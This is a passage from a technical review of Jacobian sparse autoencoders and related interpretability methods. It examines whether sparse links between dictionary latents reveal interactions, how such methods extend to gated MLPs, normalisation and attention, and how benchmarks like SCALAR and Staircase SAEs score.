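The model doesn't change, but the formula for J contains its W₁ and W₂, so the links depend on the MLP as well as on the dictionaries. If the MLP could only be described with dense links, no pair of dictionaries could both reconstruct the activations well and have a sparse Jacobian, and raising λ would immediately ruin the reconstruction. The range of λ in which the links thin out with little loss of reconstruction quality is therefore evidence that a sparser description of the MLP exists, though not that this description matches the way the model works. Farnik listed this as an open problem, since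 the penalty might hide causal connections that matter.

Researchers have since tried the alternative the commenter had in mind. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero. On simple tasks, pruning these models left circuits about 16 times smaller than pruning dense models with a similar training loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

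A weight-sparse transformer is a new model, however, so its circuits may not exist in the models people already use. In the 2025 paper, sparse models were also trained together with linear maps, called bridges, to and from the activations of an existing dense model. JSAEs don't need a separate sparse transformer or bridges because they describe the existing MLP directly and can't change its behaviour.

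The weight-sparse circuits have a different advantage, in that they were tested by intervention. Removing the few units in a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact made performance on the task collapse. Farnik and colleagues report no comparable test of whether a set of JSAE links is responsible for something the model does.

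## Does a sparse Jacobian show interactions or only dependence?

A JSAE makes the Jacobian sparse, but each entry in the Jacobian is a derivative, which describes only the effect of a very small change in an input latent. An entry near zero could therefore hide a strong connection that appears when the latent changes a lot, for example when a researcher switches it off. Farnik and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with experiments.

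### Moving one latent at a time

They took real tokens, picked an active input latent and an active output latent at random, and varied the input latent while holding the other input latents fixed. This gives the output latent's activation as a function of the input latent's. They varied the input latent from 0 to 5, or to 1 above its actual value if that was higher (the median value was 2.5). In a second test, they subtracted 1 from the input latent and checked whether the change in the output latent matched the Jacobian entry in size.

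| test | sample | model and layer | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape of the curve | 10,000 curves | not named | 88% linear, 10% JumpReLU-like, 2% neither |
| subtracting 1 | 10 million pairs | Pythia-410m, layer 15 | entry matches the change for 97.7% |
| subtracting 1 | 10,000 pairs | Pythia-70m, layer 3 | entry matches the change for 97.5% |

A JumpReLU is zero up to a threshold, where it jumps and then rises in a straight line. A linear curve has the same slope everywhere, so the Jacobian entry gives the effect of large changes as well as small ones. The curves were linear more often with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs. Farnik and colleagues also estimated each curve's second derivative and found that it was effectively zero for the vast majority of curves.

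In most of the exceptions in the second test, the Jacobian entry was near zero but the output latent changed a lot. The input latent's value was just above a jump, and subtracting 1 moved it to the flat part of the curve, where the output latent is off. The jumps probably come from the output SAE's TopK rule, which switches a latent off once 32 others score higher. The exceptions are 2.3% of pairs in the larger model, or about 24 of the 1,024 active pairs on a token, which is a fair number for a method meant to leave each output latent with only a few links.

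The 97.7% is also easier to reach than it looks, because the typical entry in that layer is only about 0.0007. For most pairs, the test compares a predicted change near zero with an actual change near zero. A separate figure for the strong links would be more informative. Still, the curves are good evidence that the Jacobian measures dependence well for most pairs, even when changes are not tiny.

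### What linearity leaves open

All these tests move one latent and hold the others fixed. Now take y = ab, the standard example of an interaction. As a function of a alone it is a straight line with slope b, so it would pass every test above. Its Jacobian is (b, a), which means that the link from a vanishes when b is zero and gets stronger as b grows. The function y = a² + b² fails the tests because it curves, although its two inputs don't interact. Passing the tests and having an interaction are separate matters:

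| function | linear in each input alone? | do a and b interact? |
|---|---|---|
| 2a + 5b | yes | no |
| ab | yes | yes |
| a² + b² | no | no |
| (a + b)² | no | yes |

Farnik and colleagues estimated second derivatives along a single latent, ∂²y/∂a². An interaction between two latents is a mixed derivative, ∂²y/∂a∂b, and they report none. In the negation circuit, Pearce and colleagues found negligible self-interactions among the features, so varying either the negation or the sentiment feature alone changes the "not-good" latent's score almost linearly. Farnik and colleagues' tests would therefore classify the best-documented interaction in a bilinear language model as linear.

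No published work on JSAEs appears to make this argument, but the distinction behind it exists elsewhere. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) studies how image models combine the objects in a scene and ranks interactions by complexity. At the lowest level, two latents affect different outputs, so for every output at least one of the two first derivatives is zero. At the next level, they may affect the same output, but neither changes the other's effect, so the mixed second derivative is zero. Higher levels allow nonzero mixed second derivatives but require mixed derivatives of some higher order to be zero.

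The JSAE penalty pushes each output latent to depend on fewer input latents, which leaves researchers far fewer places to look for interactions. If an output latent never depends on more than one input latent, it can't contain an interaction between two. If it depends on five, ten pairs could interact, compared with 496 if it depends on 32.

But this holds only for links that are absent on every input. In y = ab, the link from a is absent wherever b is zero, so a reader who ruled it out based on such a token would miss the interaction. The penalty also doesn't favour sums over products. At a = b = 1, both y = ab and y = a + b have two Jacobian entries of 1.

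Near-linearity provides some indirect evidence about interactions, because the same hidden units produce both kinds of second derivative. The mixed derivative of an ordinary MLP is the sum of vₕpₕqₕσ″(zₕ) over its hidden units, where pₕ and qₕ measure how strongly latents a and b drive unit h. The second derivative along a alone has pₕ² in place of pₕqₕ. Both sums are zero when every unit that a drives is on a linear part of the nonlinearity. But the sum for a alone can also be zero because the contributions of curved units cancel, and in that case the mixed sum can be nonzero. For example, the product ab equals ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, in which the two a² terms cancel and the two ab terms add up.

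In a layer with random weights, a typical mixed derivative is about 0.58 times as large as a typical second derivative along one latent. Small curvature along single latents would then suggest that individual interactions are small. But each active latent has 31 active partners, and if they all changed by equal amounts in random directions, they would change its slope about three times as much as an equal change in the latent itself. This is only a rough guide, because trained weights aren't random, but it shows how a link can be nearly linear on each token and still have different slopes on different tokens.

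### How steady is a link?

A more direct check is to follow one Jacobian entry across many tokens. If the layer only added up straight-line effects, the entry for a given pair of latents would be the same on every token where both are active. Farnik and colleagues didn't run this as a test of interactions, but they published summary statistics that bear on it:

| median over pairs of latents | Pythia-70m, layer 3 | Pythia-160m, layer 7 | Pythia-410m, layer 15 |
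|---|---|---|---|
| tokens on which both are active | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| average size of the entry | 0.0087 | 0.0045 | 0.00068 |
| standard deviation of the entry | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.00026 |
| deviation divided by size | 25% | 25% | 38% |

In the largest model, the strength of a link varies between tokens by roughly a third of its average size. This is more variation than a layer that only adds up fixed contributions would produce, but much less than if links switched fully on and off.

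The percentages are rough. Dividing one median by another doesn't give the median of the ratios, since the two medians can come from different pairs. A standard deviation from two or three tokens is very uncertain and tends to be too low. The tokens may also come from almost identical passages. For the pair that responds to parts of German names, three of the 12 examples in the paper are advertisements for chocolate eggs sold at a shop called Engen.

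A link can also vary for reasons other than an interaction between two latents. If the curve for a latent bends, its slope depends on the latent's own activation. The slopes also depend on the part of the MLP's input that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Even when an interaction is the cause, the standard deviation doesn't show which other latent is involved.

The statistics can also miss an interaction completely, because they cover only tokens on which the input and output latents are both active. Suppose that a and b are each either 0 or 1 and that y = ab. The output latent is active only when both inputs are 1, and then both Jacobian entries are 1. On all other tokens the output latent is off, so its entries are zero by definition under TopK and aren't counted. The recorded entries are therefore always 1. Even an AND gate would look like two constant links, just as y = a + b − 1 followed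 by a threshold would.

### From the table to the Jacobian and back

In a bilinear layer, the relation between the two kinds of sparsity is simple algebra. The first derivatives of an output y = xᵀQx are 2Qx, which varies from token to token, while the second derivatives are fixed at 2Q. In terms of latents, if Tⱼₖ is the table entry for input latents j and k and zₖ is the activation of latent k, the link from latent j has strength

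∂y/∂zⱼ = 2 Σₖ Tⱼₖ zₖ

Latent j has a link to y only if Tⱼₖ is nonzero for at least one active latent k. A sparse table therefore gives few links on sparse inputs. For example, a dictionary might have 2,048 latents with 30 active at a time, and each latent might interact with 20 others in producing y. If these partners are active together no more often than chance, each active latent has about a 25% chance of having an active partner, so about seven of the 30 have a link to y.

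The reverse doesn't follow, because even a large entry Tⱼₖ adds nothing to the Jacobian on any token in the dataset if its two latents are never active together. A JSAE penalty on a bilinear layer would therefore not penalize such entries, and they could take effect on unusual text that combines the features for the first time.

A Jacobian entry can also be zero because terms cancel. If y = a(b − c) and b always equals c in the data, the entry for a is zero on every token, even though a interacts with both b and c. A sparse Jacobian therefore describes the layer's behavior on the data, not on all inputs as a sparse table does.

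### Penalising mixed derivatives

If sparse first derivatives don't guarantee few interactions, the obvious remedy is to penalise the mixed second derivatives. *The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles, Peebles and colleagues, 2020) does this for image generators, networks that turn a short vector of latents into a picture. The penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the Hessian H, the matrix of an output's second derivatives.

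Computing H in full is slow, so they estimate the penalty with random vectors v whose entries are all +1 or −1. In the product vᵀHv, each diagonal entry is multiplied by vᵢ² = 1, so it contributes the same amount for every v, while the contributions of the off-diagonal entries change sign with v. The variance of vᵀHv is therefore twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. For y = ab, vᵀHv is +2 or −2, so the variance is 4. For y = a² + b², vᵀHv is always 4, so the variance is zero. The variance therefore distinguishes these two functions, which the tests on single latents can't do.

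The product itself comes from three runs of the network:

vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

Here G is the network, z its latents and ε a step of 0.1. Two random vectors are usually enough for the estimate. Because the step is finite, the estimate also works for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

With the penalty, single latents often came to control recognisable properties. In a generator trained on photographs and line drawings of shoes, one latent determined whether the picture was a photograph or a drawing. On simple scenes that varied in four ways, the penalty also left six of the 12 latents with almost no effect. Peebles and colleagues point out that a generator that ignores its latents has no mixed derivatives, so the penalty partly rewards a generator for using its latents less.

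Brady and colleagues also want to limit interactions, but they consider penalties on high-order derivatives intractable beyond toy data. They instead penalise attention weights so that each pixel attends to as few objects as possible. This penalises shared dependence, and in this respect it is closer to a JSAE than to a Hessian penalty. On one set of images, their regularised model reproduced the reflections of objects in one another, which are real interactions, while a decoder that handles each object separately could not.

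For a single MLP with TopK dictionaries, computation seems to be a smaller obstacle. The formula for the mixed derivatives uses the same matrices as the Jacobian, with σ″ in place of σ′. A token with 32 active latents on each side has 32³ = 32,768 mixed derivatives. For the MLPs in Pythia-410m, computing them would take about 134 million multiplications, roughly half of what the Jacobian already needs. Training would take further computation to differentiate the penalty. Like the Jacobian, the mixed derivatives would not capture changes in which latents are active.

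A harder problem is that changing the dictionary can make an interaction disappear. The product ab becomes half the difference of two squares when it is written along the eigenvectors of its interaction matrix, and that form has no mixed derivative. A mixed-derivative penalty could therefore replace latents for "negation" and "sentiment" with latents for their sum and difference, which are harder to understand. The limit on active latents discourages this replacement, because a text with only negation would activate both new latents. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is stronger.

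### Interactions between language-model latents

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply a mixed-derivative penalty to the latents of a language model. *PolySAE* (2026) adds interactions on purpose, with a decoder in which "coffee" and "star" together represent Starbucks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) comes closest to such a penalty. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that describes several layers with one set of latents. For each hidden unit on each token, the method finds the latent with the largest input to that unit and penalises the inputs from all the others.

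This reduces interactions because the mixed derivative contains the product pₕqₕ, which is zero if no unit receives input from both latents. The condition is stricter than necessary, since two latents can share a unit without interacting where its activation function is locally linear. A layer that met the condition for every pair of latents could only add up their separate effects. To describe an AND gate, the dictionary would need an input latent for the combination, which would move the interaction from the MLP into the dictionary.

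In a model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories, the penalty raised the largest latent's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The researchers then removed all but the largest latent at each unit. With a moderate penalty, this retained 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. A penalty five times as strong halved the quality of the full reconstruction in the middle layer. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error was similar in the Pythia models. These tests remove many latents at once and measure the effect on the model's predictions, whereas the linearity tests on JSAEs change one latent at a time. They measure how concentrated the inputs are but don't test whether pairs of latents still interact.

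Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, intervened on larger models, including Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, to measure interactions. For each prompt in their main experiments, they took the 16 most active SAE latents at one layer, removed random subsets and recorded a behaviour such as the preference for the correct verb form. They then fitted a formula that adds up a separate effect for each latent, and calculated the share of variance it left unexplained in new subsets.

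The typical unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but it was often small, at about 2% for verb agreement in Mistral, for example. An AND gate of two latents would score 33%, because a sum still explains two thirds of its variance. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. When the researchers removed only half of each latent's contribution, the unexplained share fell, so small interventions make a model look more additive than it is.

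When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 directions with random rotations of them, the unexplained share rose in all 18 settings. In the Mistral example, it rose from 2% to 12%. Ordinary SAEs therefore already find directions whose effects are mostly additive, without a training penalty to encourage this.

These results include the effects of all later layers, so they can't show how much of the interaction arises in any one MLP. But the same procedure would work on a JSAE. A researcher could switch off random subsets of the 32 active input latents, run the MLP, and check whether adding pairwise terms to a sum of single-latent effects better predicts each output latent.

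## Can links be made sparse across more than one feed-forward layer?

In the JSAE experiments, the two SAEs sit immediately before and after a single MLP. Following a feature further through a model would require links that also cross the residual connection, normalisation and attention. Farnik and colleagues listed the restriction to one MLP as a limitation and expected later work to remove it fairly easily. As of December 2026, no published version of JSAEs appears to handle gated MLPs, attention or several layers, although some of the obstacles are smaller than they look.

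### Gated MLPs

The product rule extends the JSAE formula to a gated MLP, y = P[(Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)]. Let a = Wx and b = Vx. A small change in x affects hidden unit h through aₕ, at the rate σ(bₕ), and through bₕ, at the rate aₕσ′(bₕ). If E again contains the encoder rows of the active output latents and D the decoder columns of the active input latents, the Jacobian is

J = (EP) · [diag(σ(b)) · (WD) + diag(a ⊙ σ′(b)) · (VD)]

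This needs four matrix products instead of three. Without σ, the bracket becomes diag(b)WD + diag(a)VD, which is the case of a bilinear layer.

A SwiGLU unit outputs a · Swish(b). When a = 3 and b = 0, Swish is zero and its slope is 0.5, so a latent that drives only a has no link through the unit, while a latent that drives only b has a link of strength 1.5 per unit of drive. When a = 3 and b = 4, the strengths are 3.9 for the first latent and 3.2 for the second.

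These multipliers may make the links harder to make sparse than in GPT-2-style MLPs, where the slope of GELU stays between about −0.13 and 1.13. In a gated layer, both multipliers can grow without limit. For a latent to have no link through a unit on any token, it must affect neither a nor b.

### Normalisation

Fillingham and colleagues extended the formula to a feed-forward block, which normalises its input, runs the MLP and adds the result to the original vector. If the normalisation h acts on each entry separately, the Jacobian is

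J = E(I + W₂ diag(σ′) W₁ diag(h′))D

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, through which an input latent directly affects an output latent in proportion to the overlap between their directions.

LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector and divides by the standard deviation, so every output entry depends on every input entry. Fillingham and colleagues calculated that storing its derivatives takes a full matrix for each token, which they considered impractical during training. They therefore fine-tuned their model to use DynamicTanh instead, which applies a tanh function to each entry separately. This loses one advantage of JSAEs, which is that they leave the model unchanged.

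Nobody has to store that matrix, however. For RMSNorm, let s be the root mean square of x, x̂ = x/s the normalised vector and d its width. If the input moves along a decoder direction f, the normalised vector moves by

[f − x̂(x̂·f)/d] / s

This takes one dot product for each active latent. With LayerNorm, the only differences are that f's mean is subtracted from f and x̂ is computed after centring. Normalisation therefore looks like a minor obstacle, though no published work appears to have trained JSAEs this way. Fillingham and colleagues report JSAE results only for the bare MLP.

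### Attention

Attention is harder because an output latent can depend on latents at every earlier position. In a text of 1,024 tokens with 32 active latents per token, an MLP has about one million possible links and an attention layer has about 540 million.

A latent also affects later latents by changing both the information that an attention head copies and the positions it attends to. Most methods for tracing features keep only the effect on the copied information. If the attention weight from position t to position s is a constant p, a head contributes p · (e·Mf) to the link between an earlier latent with decoder direction f and a later one with encoder direction e, where M is the head's fixed matrix for copying information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that links computed through transcoders also treat attention weights as constant, so they can't explain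 how the model routed its attention. Bilinear attention would make these weights a polynomial, but only in a model trained with it.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) takes freezing further by treating the gates, the softmax and the normalisation as constants when computing gradients. This turns a modern language model into a linear map that gives the same output as the model on one given input. The map differs from the model's Jacobian. In a gated layer, freezing σ(Vx) removes the second of the two terms derived above. For y = ab with b frozen, the map gives the right output but attributes all of it to a.

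The true derivatives are easier to compute for SAEs that are already trained than during training. Li computed links across whole transformer blocks, including attention and normalisation, using one forward derivative for each active latent and holding all other positions fixed. Using a penalty during training would require computing those derivatives on every token and then differentiating them again.

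Like the original JSAE penalty, a penalty of this kind would miss the effect of latents switching on or off. Li measured this effect in five public pairs of TopK SAEs. When switching off one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer, the latents that switched on or off there accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change. In a pair of SAEs with ReLU instead of TopK, such latents accounted for only 5%. A JSAE across a whole block might therefore work better without TopK, but it would lose the guarantee that only k × k links per token matter.

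### Testing links by cutting them

Fillingham and colleagues wanted a measure that works for any pair of SAEs, whatever lies between them. Their benchmark, SCALAR, removes links from the running model and records the damage:

1. Rank all links from upstream latents to downstream latents with Integrated Gradients, using five points on each path and 576 samples of text.
2. Keep the n strongest links and cut the rest. For each downstream latent, set every upstream latent without a link to it to zero, run the part of the model between the two SAEs, and keep only that one latent's new value.
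3. Put the new values back into the model and compute the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's. This is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical.
4. Repeat for many values of n and plot the divergence against n. The area under the curve is the absolute score, and lower is better. Dividing it by the total number of possible links gives the relative score.

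The paper calls this "interaction sparsity", but the links it measures are dependences.

Fillingham and colleagues warn that either score can mislead. The absolute score can favour a small dictionary with dense links, because a small dictionary has few links to begin with. Adding latents that never activate improves the relative score, because their unused links count towards the total.

Two other choices affect the results. The baseline is the original model, not the model with the SAEs inserted, so poor reconstruction raises the whole curve even when no link is missing. The area under the curve also gives every link count equal weight. The dictionaries in the main experiments have 512 latents each, giving 262,144 possible links, so half of the horizontal axis covers models that keep more than 131,072 of them. The first thousand links, the ones a person might read, take up 0.4%. The absolute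 score therefore depends mostly on how well the model works with a large share of its links intact.

### JSAEs under the test

The main experiments use a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Each SAE has 10 active latents per token. These are the absolute scores across each MLP:

| | layer 0 | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
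| TopK SAEs | 977 | 55,500 | 157,000 | 135,000 |
| JSAEs | 6,860 | 41,900 | 142,000 | 154,000 |
| effect of the Jacobian penalty | 602% worse | 25% better | 10% better | 14% worse |

The 8.54% overall improvement mentioned earlier comes from adding scores printed in units of 10,000 to scores printed in units of 100,000 without converting them. After conversion, the totals are about 348,000 and 345,000, so JSAEs did about 1% better.

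The large relative change in layer 0 hardly affects the total, because both scores there are tiny. Fillingham and colleagues suspect poor tuning. They tried 12 penalty strengths in each layer and reported the best, but in layers 0 and 3 all 12 did worse than no penalty. In layer 0, even the weakest penalty multiplied the score by 7.5, so a still weaker one might have done better. Switching the penalty off in those two layers and keeping it in the middle ones would improve the total by about 8%.

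An appendix measures link sparsity separately from reconstruction quality by comparing each cut model with the uncut model that contains the same SAEs. By this measure, the strongest penalty lowered the score in layer 2 by 91%, which means that far fewer links were needed to reproduce the SAEs' behavior. The ordinary score in the same layer rose to 2.6 times its original value because the SAEs had become much worse at reproducing the model. In layer 3, the penalty made both scores worse at every strength. These results support the claim that a JSAE penalty can reduce the number of links that matter under intervention, but only in some layers, and it makes reconstruction worse.

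### Reusing features from earlier layers

Much of what SAEs find in one layer's residual stream is still there in the next. SAEs trained separately on each layer have to relearn this information, and they may divide it up differently. A single feature that only passes through a layer can then appear to affect several downstream latents. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe this waste of capacity in *ReSAE*, and add that replacing several layers with their reconstructions at once can have effects that tests on single layers don't predict.

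Fillingham and colleagues propose the Staircase SAE. The first dictionary has n latents. The second contains the same n latents plus n new ones, the third adds another n, and so on. Layers share the weights of the latents they have in common, but each has its own biases, so a layer can switch off an old latent by giving it a large negative bias. The design needs only about 1.5% more parameters than separate SAEs of width n. At a given layer, 55% to 75% of the active latents came from earlier layers. The method requires no Jacobian, so attention and normalisation pose no difficulty.

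Across whole transformer blocks, the published totals are 63.15% better than TopK SAEs on the relative score and 29.46% worse on the absolute one. These totals mix units too. In common units, they are 72% better and 64% worse. The scores for individual blocks show why the two measures disagree:

| | block 0 | block 1 | block 2 | block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| possible links, compared with TopK SAEs | 2 times | 6 times | 12 times | 20 times |
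| absolute score | 7% better | 65% worse | 107% worse | 126% worse |
| relative score | 53% better | 73% better | 83% better | 89% better |
| relative score if the absolute scores were equal | 50% better | 83% better | 92% better | 95% better |

The division alone explains the last row, because a dictionary pair with 20 times as many possible links gets a 95% better relative score for the same area. After block 0, Staircase SAEs improve by less than that. The relative score also divides by links that the test never restored. The curves stop at 262,144 links for every dictionary, which is all the possible links for a TopK pair but only 5% of them for the Staircase pair in block 3. Dividing by the full number counts the missing 95% of the curve as zero divergence.

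Across feed-forward blocks, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible links. Its absolute score was 55% better in block 0 but 2% to 10% worse in the others, so block 0 provides the clearest evidence for the design.

Fillingham and colleagues also tested three feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Staircase SAEs did 38.7% better on the relative score and 22.6% worse on the absolute score. Equal areas would have produced a 50% gain on the relative score, so the smaller gain here again reflects a loss.

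The test also used only three prompts and kept at most one million of the 604 million possible links between two TopK dictionaries. Dividing the areas by the range of links kept gives an average divergence of about 6 to 10 nats per token. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give at most 10.8, so the pruned models had probably lost most of their ability to predict text. Comparing two badly broken models is weak evidence about which dictionaries would give a compact, working circuit.

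The sharing didn't make individual latents worse. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind from GPT-2 Small, people preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

### Training latents to predict latents

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) change the training target. Each layer's dictionary first learns to predict the next layer's activation vector, with 64 active latents. Training then starts again from the last layer and works backwards, with 32 active latents, so that each layer's latents predict the next layer's latents.

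The researchers measured how strongly each latent's decoder direction overlaps with the encoder directions of the next layer's latents. In GPT-2 Small, the five largest overlaps made up 50% of the total, compared with 21% for ordinary SAEs. The weaker links remain, with the other half of the total spread over more than 12,000 latents. Results were similar in the other models, which have up to about two billion parameters.

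The comparison with SAEs is uneven, because an SAE's decoder describes the current layer and leaves out whatever the model computes before the next one. Kaneko and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure partly repeats the training objective, and treat their interventions as the main evidence. Removing the most active latents changed the model's output more than the same intervention did with most of the alternatives. But this doesn't test whether the weak links are dispensable, because it removes latents rather than links. Each dictionary also reads only one token position, so it can only estimate what attention brings in from other positions.

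One of their baselines used a single encoder for all layers, and its links were more spread out than those of separate SAEs (19% in the top five). Sharing features therefore doesn't automatically make the links sparser. Staircase SAEs may avoid this problem because they also share their decoders and add new latents at each layer.

### Removing links with a mask

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a forum post about early-stage work, describes a way to remove links completely. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and helps reconstruct the outputs of that MLP and all later ones, as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains. One latent can therefore replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. The post's method puts such a transcoder at every layer, together with an SAE on the attention output.

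When attention patterns and normalisation scales are frozen, each latent's score is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier latents. The weights are fixed overlaps between decoder and encoder directions. A mask learned during training multiplies each weight by 1 or 0, and a penalty pushes the mask towards 0. Each link is therefore present on all inputs or on none.

Each training step runs the dictionaries twice. In one pass, their inputs are the model's real activations. In the other, their inputs come only from earlier latents through the unmasked links, so errors build up from layer to layer. Training on this pass alone would probably be unstable, and the dictionaries might reproduce the activations by a mechanism different from the model's. The loss therefore includes the reconstruction errors of both passes and a term that keeps the two passes close to each other.

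The experiments used Pythia-70m, with 4,096 latents in each dictionary and 16 of them active per token. In the version the post examines most closely, the median latent had about 100 links. Allowing more links improved the reconstruction, but it remained poor, and even with no links masked it was worse than that of separately trained dictionaries. Many latents never activated. This also happened in dictionaries trained the standard way, so the masks probably aren't the main cause, though even more latents died in the masked pass.

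Many of the links made sense. A latent for capitalised words after "of" depended on latents for "of", and a latent for biographies depended on latents for words such as "university". Other links didn't make sense, such as a strong one from a latent for prefixes like "multi-" and "twin-" to a latent for two or three objects, as in "three apples".

The latent for words after "of" had 169 links, mostly from latents that respond to "of" in slightly different contexts. Researchers call this feature splitting. The model may use a single direction for "of", but the dictionary has no latent for it, so the mask has to keep a link from each of the split latents. A penalty on links could in principle favour a single "of" latent, but it didn't here. The researcher suggests other kinds of SAE that split features less, and mentions an argument that the problem may be fundamental, since a model can use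 both a broad feature ("animal") and a specific one ("elephant").

The researcher expects clear gains in interpretability only below about 20 links per latent, and doubts that these links offer much more than the largest weights between ordinary SAEs. The post doesn't include that comparison. The method is also difficult to scale, because each pair of dictionaries needs a mask with one entry for every pair of latents, or 17 million entries at 4,096 latents per dictionary and about a billion at 32,768.

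### Absent links and small links

Since a JSAE only weakens links, a reader has to choose a threshold below which to ignore them. The ignored links may have little effect. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, 32 links of typical strength, from input latents at their median activation, would add less than 0.06 to an output latent even if their effects all had the same sign. But researchers have to check the effect of ignored links in each layer, and small errors can accumulate across several layers.

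With a mask, the sum over the remaining links is the whole computation, so there is nothing left to check. A mask also gives a list of links that holds for all inputs, which a JSAE doesn't provide. However, the list is exact only for the replacement network that the dictionaries form. If the mask removes a link that was important in the original model, the effect appears only as reconstruction error, mixed with the errors from every other cause.

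The count of 100 links also excludes the attention patterns and normalisation scales that the replacement network takes from the original model. The direct contribution from the model's initial token vector to each latent isn't counted either, because the mask doesn't cover it.

Fixed links also restrict where interactions can occur. For given attention patterns and scales, a latent's score is a plain sum, so two earlier latents can interact only through the rule that determines which scores are kept. The network can represent an AND gate by giving a latent a score that is high enough to be kept only when both inputs are active. As with a JSAE, the links alone wouldn't reveal the gate. A reader would also need the scores of the competing latents.
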